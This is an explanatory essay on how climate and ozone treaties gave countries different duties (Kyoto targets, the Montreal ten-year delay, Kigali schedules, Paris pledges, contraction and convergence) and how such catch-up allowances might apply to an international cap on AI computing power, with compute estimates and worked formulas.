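# Climate-style catch-up allowances in a cap on advanced AI

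## AI caps, unequal starting points and the comparison with climate

An international cap on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement in which states limit how capable AI systems may become, or how much computing power anyone may use to build them. The strictest form, a freeze, stops AI capability from advancing beyond a set level. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published drafts, mostly because they believe nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than today's.

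Countries would enter a cap from very different positions. The United States is ahead, China follows, and most other states own little of the hardware. A catch-up allowance would let countries that start behind keep growing, up to a stated level or date, while the leading countries stand still or cut. The idea comes from the climate and ozone treaties, under which richer and poorer states have different duties. Little published work applies those rules to AI in detail, so much of the comparison is inference.

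### Why drafts cap computing power

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, takes more compute than any other part of development. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. The largest runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than other inputs to AI. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects that a government can keep from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share. Officials can measure computing power and check the figures. Finally, a few firms dominate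 the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

A cap on capability would target the danger more directly than a cap on compute. But a compute limit applies before there is a model to copy, while inspectors can test a model's capability only after it has been trained, and the result depends on the test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. It beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the leading models at cyber tasks. Moonshot had by then announced that it would publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone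 run a copy, within two weeks.

Compute is only an imperfect proxy for capability. The research group Epoch AI rates models' capability on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 after an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145 with an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth as much. Better algorithms and data had more than made up the difference. A fixed ceiling on FLOP would therefore slow the rise in capability without stopping it. To freeze capability, drafters would have to lower the ceiling over time or also restrict research on algorithms.

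Chips are also harder to count when their owner does not cooperate. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's AI chip production in 2025. The US government expected 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000.

### Three things a cap can limit

A training limit caps the FLOP used to train any single AI model. A stock limit caps the total AI chips or computing capacity a country may hold. Analysts usually express that capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. A capability limit caps what a model can do in tests.

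A country can be level with another on one measure and far behind on the next. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a capability score of 145, close to the 147 of Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released four months earlier, and the margins of error overlap. Yet Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 120 times Kimi's, though it marks that figure as speculative. Moonshot would therefore have had a great deal of room to grow under a limit on training compute set at Grok 4's level, but almost none under a capability limit set at Grok 4's score.

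Stocks determine how quickly a country can reach a training limit, and how often. The length of a run in days is

days = F ÷ (N × r × 86,400)

where F is the FLOP in the run, N the number of H100-equivalents, r the useful operations each performs per second, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. A reasonable value for r is 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed in ordinary training arithmetic. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By this formula it would need about 180 days for a run of Grok 4's estimated size. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would need less than two weeks. One training limit would bind both sites equally, and Colossus 2 could reach it 14 times while Horinger reached it once.

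Countries also use chips to run finished models, and a larger stock of chips can run more copies at once. Epoch AI found in 2026 that users other than the top AI companies had much of the world's AI compute. A country's largest training run is therefore a poor measure of how many chips it has.

### Who holds what in 2026

Stanford HAI put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

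Analysts agree that the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but estimates published in 2026 put its ratio to China's anywhere from about 7 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The low figure follows from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production data to trace the countries where chips ended up. The high figure follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which assigns chips to the companies that own them. The Epoch AI ratios in the table come from dividing its percentages.

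| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Location of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | National stock of AI chips, weighted by effectiveness | not given | not given | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Ownership of AI compute at the end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest firms) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |

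Smuggling explains part of the spread. The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls and computing capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the ownership figures raises China's share from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent and lowers the ratio to roughly 9 to 1.

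China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but puts China's share at about 11 per cent, because it measures electric power instead of computing capacity, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The H100-equivalent may overstate the capacity of Chinese hardware. Analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, and a chip's working speed can differ from its peak. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found Huawei's best chip delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. An agreement that capped national stocks would have to settle on a unit first, and the choice could double or halve China's apparent share.

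By the location estimate, all other countries together have about 18 per cent. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

The gap in models is much narrower. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi K3 then led Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, to write that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On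 Kimi K3*, thought the model did better on benchmarks than in practical use and guessed that the gap was six months, with four as the minimum. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. The year's evidence suggests a gap of four to nine months. The claim of parity relies heavily on benchmark results for one model, and the cyber tests are evidence against it.

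Some reports give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the AI Index, reported a 2.7 per cent difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models, and counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Leading models score so close together that a difference of 3 per cent can represent half a year of work.

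Money is the most unequal measure. According to Cai and Guan, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Those totals omit state funding, so they overstate the difference in resources. McGuire estimated American cloud companies' spending on data centres at seven times that of their Chinese competitors.

### What a freeze would lock in

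If governments froze every country's stock of chips at its current level, the United States would keep about 12 million H100-equivalents, China 1.7 million, and the rest of the world about 3 million combined. These figures apply the location shares to the AI Index total. Climate negotiators use the term grandfathering for allowances based on what each country already has or emits. Equal percentage cuts would not improve a latecomer's relative position either. If the leader holds L, the latecomer holds l, and both cut by a fraction c, the new ratio is (1 − c)L ÷ (1 − c)l, which still equals L ÷ l.

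A uniform training limit would still allow a latecomer to train models up to the limit, so it looks more even-handed. But the leader would keep any stronger models it had already trained, unless the agreement made it give them up, and it would have far more chips to run them on.

Whether a freeze would leave latecomers worse off than no agreement depends on what it freezes. Chinese companies' share of world compute has fallen, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. If this trend continues, freezing stocks of chips at today's ratio could suit China better than open competition. Large American chip exports would alter that comparison, and US rules issued in January 2026 allow Chinese customers to buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do.

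China has been catching up in model capability. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that openly released models, which include many of China's best, were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. A capability freeze would stop China when it had nearly caught up. McGuire, who wants to keep the export controls, argues that the United States still leads only in compute, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. If that is right, a cap on national stocks of compute would preserve the United States' lead where it is largest.

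Developing countries raised a similar objection in climate negotiations. Industrialised countries had grown rich while burning fossil fuels, and developing countries argued that equal limits would hold them back over a problem they had done little to cause. In the 1992 climate convention, governments responded with the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty but owe different amounts. The later Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries, those listed in the convention's Annex I. Campaigners proposed going further with contraction and convergence, a plan to cut global emissions while moving national shares to equality per person.

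In AI, the complaint has so far been more about access than about limits. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion means giving developing countries the means to evaluate models, build datasets and use computing power, and that signing an agreement is not enough. They are discussing AI governance in general and do not propose a right to grow under a freeze, though their argument could be extended to support one. They also warn against treating the Global South as one bloc. Latecomers include both China, which is a few months behind and has perhaps two million H100-equivalents, and states with almost no AI chips. A schedule that let China catch up might not help the others.

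There are four positions on how a cap should handle unequal starting points. They differ on whether catch-up growth is compatible with the safety reason for a freeze, and on whether states would accept a catch-up schedule and keep to it.

- One limit for everyone: all countries accept the same ceiling from the start, and latecomers receive access to AI services and money in place of a right to grow.
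- Growth for latecomers and cuts for leaders: national allowances move towards each other until they meet at an agreed share, such as equality per person.
- A shared ceiling: leaders stop at a level that the parties judge safe, and latecomers may rise to that level but not beyond it.
- Keeping the lead: the agreement preserves the existing order, because its supporters think the world is safer with the present leader in front than with several equal rivals.

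## How the climate and ozone treaties gave countries different duties

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, gave developing countries the same duties as everyone else but ten more years to meet them. The climate treaties first exempted developing countries from emission limits, but since 2015 every country has chosen its own limits.

### Two grounds for different duties

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) first appeared in Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which countries adopted in June 1992. Under Principle 7, states' responsibilities differ because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries acknowledge a responsibility because their societies put pressure on the global environment and because they have the technology and money to act.

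The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed at the same conference, binds states, while the Rio Declaration does not. The Convention's wording, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992), is also narrower. Under Article 3, states should protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should take the lead. "Capabilities" means ability to act, and the article does not mention past contribution. Governments noted only in the preamble that most historical and current emissions had come from developed countries, and that developing countries' share would grow as they met their needs. The drafters did not tie that statement to anyone's duties, though Depledge (2019), in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, thinks it justifies the different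 commitments that follow.

Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, attributes the difference between the two texts to governments being more cautious when they negotiate a binding treaty. American negotiators proposed amendments to make the principle serve only as guidance and to limit it to the convention, so that it could not become part of general international law.

How long a duty lasts depends on whether it is based on contribution or capability. A country's past emissions still count after it cuts its current ones, so a duty based on contribution can last indefinitely. A duty based on capability depends on present wealth and technology, so a country that catches up can acquire it. In 1992 both grounds implied duties for mostly the same countries, but they now imply different duties for large, fast-growing economies such as China's.

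Under an AI cap, it would be easier to base countries' duties on their capability than on their responsibility for the danger from AI. Analysts already estimate countries' chips, investment and models, but there is no accepted account of how much each country has contributed to that danger.

### Annex I and the 1992 convention

Article 4 of the climate convention requires every party to publish an inventory of its emissions, run a national programme to limit climate change and report on its progress. Countries in Annex I, meaning the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe, must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels by 2000. Wold, Hunter and Powers (2013) point out in *The Kyoto Protocol* that this aim was not legally binding.

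Annex II, a shorter list that leaves out the former communist states, names the countries that must pay. They owe developing countries the full agreed cost of reporting and the "incremental" cost of agreed measures, which is the extra cost of a cleaner option over the ordinary one. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries provide the money and technology.

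Negotiators set no income or emissions threshold for Annex I. The list roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of rich market economies, but according to Rajamani states put themselves on it. The parties can amend the list only with the approval of the country concerned, and a country outside it can volunteer by notifying the UN. The convention therefore has no graduation rule requiring a country that has grown rich to take on full duties. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar could stay off the list as long as they liked.

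### The Berlin Mandate and Kyoto's targets

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed that the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels was inadequate. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, was to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries without introducing new commitments for developing ones. They adopted the resulting Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it entered into force in 2005.

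Each target is a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The protocol turns it into an allowance for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

Wold and colleagues give the example of a country that emitted 500 million tonnes in 1990 and has a target of 92 per cent of that level. It may emit an average of 460 million tonnes a year, or 2,300 million over the five-year period. Using a five-year total allows for cold winters and business cycles. A country could exceed its total by buying allowances from other Annex I countries, or by earning credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries.

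The targets, from Annex B of the *Kyoto Protocol* (1997), differed a good deal among the countries that had them.

| Target (% of base year) | Countries |
|---|---|
| 92 | European Community and its 15 members, Switzerland, most of central and eastern Europe |
| 93 | United States |
| 94 | Canada, Hungary, Japan, Poland |
| 95 | Croatia |
| 100 | New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine |
| 101 | Norway |
| 108 | Australia |
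| 110 | Iceland |

Together the targets amounted to a cut of about 5.2 per cent. The United States accepted a 7 per cent cut, while Australia won the right to emit 8 per cent more than in 1990. For most of the talks the Europeans and Americans had wanted the same percentage cut for every industrialised country. Australia, Japan, Norway and Iceland argued that countries differed too much in their natural resources and in how they produced and used energy. No formula produced the final numbers, which Wold and colleagues describe as the outcome of bargaining. They report that the developing countries were the most disappointed by the lack of a formula, because they expected to need one when their own turn came to take on targets.

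The European Community then divided its joint 8 per cent cut among its members. Germany and Denmark agreed to cut their emissions by 21 per cent and Britain by 12.5 per cent, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27 per cent, Greece by 25, Spain by 15 and Ireland by 13. These increases were catch-up allowances within a shrinking total. In 1990 Germany emitted 14.7 tonnes per person and Portugal 7.0, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. With populations held constant, the targets would bring them to 11.6 and 8.9 tonnes, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.

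The targets match income more closely than emissions per person. The four countries allowed the largest increases were the four then poor enough to draw on the EU's Cohesion Fund. Wold and colleagues attribute the large cuts to high emissions per person, but by their own figures Ireland, one of those four, emitted 16.0 tonnes per person, more than Germany. If the group missed its joint target, each member would be responsible for its own. No other group of countries copied the arrangement, which relied on a union whose richer members were already funding development in the poorer ones.

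The choice of base year also caused problems. Russia's emissions had collapsed with its economy after 1990, so a target of 100 per cent of its 1990 level gave it a large surplus to sell. Some fast-growing developing countries had already added 25 to 40 per cent to their 1990 emissions and feared a flat cut from that baseline. The problem would be much worse for AI because world AI compute is more than tripling each year. Moving the base year by one year would change a country's allowance by far more than the 18 percentage points between Kyoto's strictest and loosest targets.

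Several governments proposed ways for exempt countries to take on duties. The EU suggested a wider list that included South Korea and Mexico. The United States proposed that every country have a binding limit by about 2005. New Zealand wanted developing countries, except the least developed, to take on limits in a later period if the industrialised countries had met theirs first. Developing countries rejected all of these proposals as breaches of the Berlin Mandate.

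Raúl Estrada, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, proposed a milder article that would have let developing countries volunteer for a target. At least 35 developing countries supported it on the final night. China, India and Brazil were among its opponents, many of whom feared that rich countries would press them to volunteer one by one. Estrada dropped the article, so developing countries entered the protocol with no limit and no date for adopting one. The US Senate had already opposed such an exemption in its Byrd–Hagel resolution.

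### The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay

The ozone negotiators had solved the same problem differently ten years earlier. The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its drafters weighted each chemical by its power to destroy ozone so a single figure could cover them all, much as the H100-equivalent covers different chips. Depledge writes that the climate negotiators followed the ozone treaty on some points and deliberately departed from it on others. Their treatment of developing countries is one of the clearest departures.

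Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay each control measure by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs". A country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year, either when the treaty took effect for it or at any time before 1999. Factories in developed countries could somewhat exceed their own production limits to supply qualifying countries.

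During the ten-year delay, a country's consumption could grow only to the same 0.3 kilograms per person. When the delay ended, the country had to cut from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. These limits kept countries from building up a large baseline by expanding beforehand.

The ceiling was well below what the leaders used. Americans consumed more than a kilogram each in 1986, and the treaty at first required developed countries only to halve their consumption, which would have left the United States at about 0.6 kilograms per person. The original bargain let latecomers grow to about half that level. But a per-person ceiling can still permit a large national total. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly a third of world consumption at the time.

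A ceiling on chips per person would have the same property. The United States has about 35 H100-equivalents per thousand people and China about 1.2. If a treaty let latecomers rise to two per thousand, China's stock could grow from 1.7 million to 2.8 million, and India could hold 2.9 million. These figures only illustrate the rule, and no published AI proposal sets such a number.

Governments later tightened the ozone schedule until every country's limit was zero. Developed countries stopped consuming CFCs, apart from a few exempt uses, at the start of 1996. Article 5 countries had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. The extra time Article 5 countries had for CFCs grew from ten years to 14, because the parties brought the developed countries' deadline forward by more than the Article 5 deadline.

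In 1990, the parties added funding by creating the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into it in proportion to their UN dues, and it covers the agreed incremental costs of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Developed and Article 5 countries each have seven seats on its executive committee. If the committee cannot reach consensus, decisions require a two-thirds vote, including a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

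The protocol also ties developing countries' duties to funding. A developing country that cannot comply because finance or technology has fallen short may notify the treaty's secretariat, and the parties then decide what to do. Until they decide, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it. Article 4.7 of the climate convention makes a similar link between funding and performance, but in 1992 developing countries had no emission limits that the funding could help them meet.

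### The Kigali Amendment's four schedules

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases had replaced CFCs in cooling equipment. They do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The parties kept the delay for developing countries but divided developed and developing countries into two groups each.

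| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

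The Kigali Amendment's groups reflect need and bargaining power as well as poverty. The slowest group includes Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the world's richest countries per person but are also very hot and depend on air conditioning.

Kigali's baselines have a weakness that a drafter of an AI cap should notice. For developing countries, the baseline years fall after the amendment, and there is no per-person ceiling like the one for CFCs, so a country that used more HFCs in those years gained a larger allowance. A full phase-out would remove this advantage by reducing every allowance to zero, but Kigali stops short of that. A country whose final cut is 85 per cent keeps 15 per cent of its baseline indefinitely, so if it doubled its baseline, it also doubled what it keeps. A freeze on AI chips would also leave countries with positive stocks, so any advantage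 they gained during the baseline years would last as long as the freeze.

### Paris and self-chosen pledges

When governments negotiated the 2015 Paris Agreement, developed countries refused to accept another treaty with fixed lists of countries, while the large developing emitters did not want to lose the protection the lists had given them. The agreement has no annex listing countries and does not refer to the old ones. It still uses the terms "developed" and "developing" without defining them, so each state can decide which it is.

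Under the Paris Agreement, every party must prepare, submit and maintain a "nationally determined contribution", a pledge whose content it chooses. Rajamani calls this self-differentiation, since states set themselves apart by what they pledge. The agreement still says that developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and it encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Each new pledge should go beyond the last.

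Each party has to explain why its pledge is "fair and ambitious", and according to Rajamani the parties mostly pick indicators that suit them. Every five years the parties review only their collective progress, so they cannot use the review to find that a particular country has done less than its share. Governments had deliberately avoided the question of how to divide the burden.

They also added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the CBDR principle itself. The phrase entered the talks in 2014, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China. China and India could argue that it changed nothing, while the United States could argue that a country's duties would now grow with its economy.

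### What the International Court of Justice decided

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. Such opinions carry legal weight but do not bind states. Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the case, credits the court with settling some old disputes over CBDR and criticises it for avoiding others.

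The court accepted both grounds for differentiation, holding that a fair division of the burden takes account of states' historical and current contributions to cumulative emissions and of their present capabilities and national circumstances. It quoted figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that attribute 57 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019 to developed countries, and 0.4 per cent to the least developed countries. Rajamani welcomes the result but concedes that the treaties contain no compelling evidence that the parties had agreed to base duties on past emissions. Several governments had spent decades keeping wording to that effect out of the treaties.

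The judges also read the Paris phrase much as the United States had. They held that a country's status as developed or developing depends on its current circumstances. They saw a group between the developed and the least developed countries that had progressed considerably since 1992, some of whose members now emit a great deal and have the means to act. Judge Xue objected that this middle group would include 110 states, compared with 40 developed and 44 least developed ones, and that the court had given no criteria for it. Rajamani agrees that the court gave no criteria, but replies that the older categories never had any either.

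The court called CBDR a guiding principle for interpreting other rules and held that it creates no new obligations by itself. Outside the treaties, states have a general duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the court found that this duty is stricter for states with greater capabilities. It did not explain whether a state's past contribution also makes the duty stricter. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland added that differentiation does not excuse a state from acting.

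The court confined CBDR to environmental law, so its opinion gives latecomers little to rely on in talks about AI. A state that wanted a lighter duty under an AI cap would have to win it in the negotiations. A developing country could still cite the court's reasoning to argue that fair burdens depend on past conduct and means, and the United States could cite it to argue that China is no longer entitled to a developing country's terms.

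### Four designs compared

Governments have often combined these designs. Kyoto exempted developing countries and set targets that varied among rich ones, and Kigali has delays and different baselines. The table's last column applies each design to a limit on national stocks of AI chips, and all of its entries are inferences.

| Design | Example | Limit on latecomers at first | How the difference ends | Version for AI chips |
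|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Kyoto, developing countries | None | Only if the country agrees | Leaders face a cap, latecomers buy freely |
| Delayed but identical duty | Montreal, CFCs | 0.3 kg per person | On a fixed date | Latecomers grow to a set level, then follow the leaders' schedule |
| Different targets | Kyoto, industrialised countries | A negotiated number for each country | At the next negotiation | Each country bargains for its own stock |
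| Self-chosen targets | Paris | Whatever the country pledges | When the country raises its pledge | Each country announces and defends its own cap |

Kyoto's exemption was permanent only in effect, since the treaty left room for later talks but had no mechanism to force a change. Of the four, only the Montreal design gave latecomers both a ceiling while they grew and a date on which growth had to stop. This was possible partly because the final limit was zero for everyone, so the parties didn't have to decide what share of a permanent allowance each country deserved. At Kyoto, African countries, China and India had wanted emission rights to follow population, or at least to converge on equal shares per person, and the treaty left that question open.

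## How contraction and convergence works, with an example in computing power

Contraction and convergence is a method for permanently dividing a limited total among countries. Governments first agree on a safe total for world emissions in each year. Each country's share of that total then moves from its present share of emissions to its share of world population by a date fixed in advance.

### Origins and supporters

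Aubrey Meyer and several others founded the Global Commons Institute in Britain in 1990 and worked out the plan over the next few years. The institute's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"* describes the dispute they wanted to settle, which was over whether to divide emission rights by national income or by population. Dividing them by income would give most of them to rich countries and roughly match existing emissions, which closely followed output. Dividing them by population would give most of them to developing countries. In 1990 the United States had about 4 per cent of the world's people and 25 per cent of its carbon dioxide emissions, while India had about 15 per cent of the people and 3 per cent of the emissions. The plan starts close to a division by income and ends with a division by population.

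India's environment minister called for convergence on equal rights per person at the 1995 Berlin conference, and the African countries made the plan their negotiating position in August 1997. On the last night at Kyoto, China and India said they would accept emissions trading only if governments agreed on "equitable allocations". Meyer (2008) reprints part of the transcript in *The Economics of Climate Change*. The African group's speaker asked for the article on trading to include a date for contraction and convergence. The American delegate, Jonathan Pershing, answered that such proposals were "elements for the future, elements perhaps for a next agreement". Governments put off the rules on trading until the following year.

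The Institute's own list of supporters is too generous, because it includes two that had not agreed to a converging schedule. One is the US Senate's Byrd–Hagel resolution, which the Institute says left room for the plan. The other is the Chinese state councillor Song Jian, who in October 1997 reported wide support in China for per-person emission standards but said that China had no responsibility to reduce its emissions.

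In June 2000, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent body funded by the British government, gave a weightier endorsement in *Royal Commission calls for transformation in the UK's use of energy* (2000). The commission called contraction and convergence the best basis for future climate agreements and wanted governments to combine it with permit trading. In its full report, which Meyer excerpts, the commission explains why it did not recommend immediate equality. Developed countries would have had to make drastic cuts at once, while developing countries would have gained rights to burn fuel that they might not be able to afford.

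The commission calculated that Britain would have to cut its emissions by almost 60 per cent by 2050 if the world kept carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million and national allowances converged that year. With a very lax limit of 1,000 parts per million, Britain would still have to cut them by about 40 per cent. Most of the cut therefore came from convergence rather than the strictness of the world limit.

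The government adopted the 60 per cent figure, as IPPR's *2050 Vision* recounts, but not the method behind it. In a petition reply that Meyer also reprints, it said committing to any particular framework would be premature. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, argued that emissions per person in emerging economies would eventually meet those of industrialised countries. No climate treaty has adopted the plan.

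### From a world total to a national allowance

The first step is to choose the world total for each year, B(t). The Institute began with estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of how much carbon the world could emit between 1990 and 2100, which were about 626 billion tonnes to keep carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million and 283 billion to keep it at 350. The Institute subtracted 50 billion tonnes for deforestation and spread the rest over the years with a smooth curve. The curve had to start at the actual emissions and growth rate of 2000, level off at a chosen target in a chosen year, and add up to the permitted total.

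This works for carbon dioxide because its effect on the climate depends mainly on total global emissions and only slightly on their timing. No one has a comparable estimate of how much computing power is safe for AI, so governments would have to set B(t) by judgement.

The second step is to set the shares. In the simplest version, a country's share in year t is

s(t) = (1 − w)e + wp

where e is its share at the start, p is its share of world population, and w is a weight that rises from 0 at the start to 1 on the convergence date. If w rises evenly over T years, it equals t ÷ T. The country's allowance is then

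allowance(t) = s(t) × B(t)

Countries' starting shares add up to 1, and so do their population shares, so the blended shares add up to 1 in every year. Latecomers can grow only by the amount that leaders give up or that a rise in the total adds, so their growth cannot push the world over its limit. The Kyoto Protocol and the Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay lacked this property, because growth in developing countries came on top of whatever developed countries were doing.

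A country's share rises if p is larger than e, but its allowance can still fall if the total shrinks faster than the share grows. The allowance in year t is larger than the starting allowance only if B(t) ÷ B(0) is greater than e ÷ s(t).

### The Institute's own formula

The Global Commons Institute used a more complicated rule, which calculates each year's share from the previous year's:

s(y+1) = s(y) − [s(y) − p(y+1)] × exp(−a(1 − t))

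The square brackets contain the gap between the country's present share and its population share. The exponential term is the fraction of that gap that the country closes in the coming year. Here t is the fraction of the schedule that has passed, from 0 to 1, and a is a number that negotiators choose. The Global Commons Institute recommended a = 4, with convergence in 2045. With a = 4, countries close about 2 per cent of the remaining gap per year at the start, 14 per cent per year at the midpoint and all of it in the final year. A higher value of a postpones more of the change until late in the schedule.

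Wittmann and Wolfsteiner (2023), in *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, prove that the two versions are interchangeable if population shares stay constant. If a country closes fractions f₁, f₂ and so on of its remaining gap in successive years, then after n years

w = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

This conversion shows that the effect of a in the Institute's formula depends on the length of the schedule. The Institute described a = 4 as giving an even balance between early and late change. Over its 45-year schedule, countries would close half the gap in 16 years and about three quarters by the midpoint. Over a ten-year schedule with the same a, they would close only 31 per cent by the midpoint, because there are fewer annual steps. Drafters of an AI agreement would probably want a schedule much shorter than 45 years, so they could not simply copy the climate setting.

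Even the word "linear" is ambiguous. *Convergence formula*, a page of documentation for an interactive climate model, divides the remaining gap by the number of years left, which produces a straight line. Wittmann and Wolfsteiner describe the Institute's linear option as one in which the fraction of the remaining gap that a country closes each year rises by a constant amount. Halfway through a ten-year schedule, countries would have closed 85 per cent of the gap under that rule, compared with 50 per cent on a straight line.

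Both the Institute and the Royal Commission wanted a cut-off year for population. After that year, a country would get no extra allowance for population growth, so governments would have no incentive to encourage it. However, allowances per person would become unequal again as some populations grew and others shrank.

### An illustration in computing power

No published AI proposal appears to contain a national convergence schedule, so the following figures only illustrate the arithmetic. They start from Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's location shares, and use rounded populations of 350 million for the United States, 1.41 billion for China and 8.3 billion for the world. The halfway point is the year w reaches 0.5. The last three columns give allowances in that year if the world total has stayed the same, halved or doubled.

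| | Share of compute now | Share of population | Holdings now (millions) | Halfway, total fixed | Halfway, total halved | Halfway, total doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4.2% | 12.3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| China | 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| All others | 18% | 78.8% | 3.1 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| World | 100% | 100% | 17.1 | 17.1 | 8.6 | 34.2 |

America's halfway share, for example, is half of 72 per cent plus half of 4.2 per cent, or 38.1 per cent. That share of 17.1 million is 6.5 million.

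With a fixed total, the United States would have to give up nearly half its computing capacity by the halfway point and 94 per cent by the convergence date, when its allowance would be 0.7 million. A country can meet a falling emissions limit by burning less fuel, but to meet a falling limit on its stock of chips, it would have to export them, destroy them, hand them over or wait for them to wear out. Waiting would do little at first, because if the stock has been growing 3.3 times a year, roughly 70 per cent of it is less than a year old.

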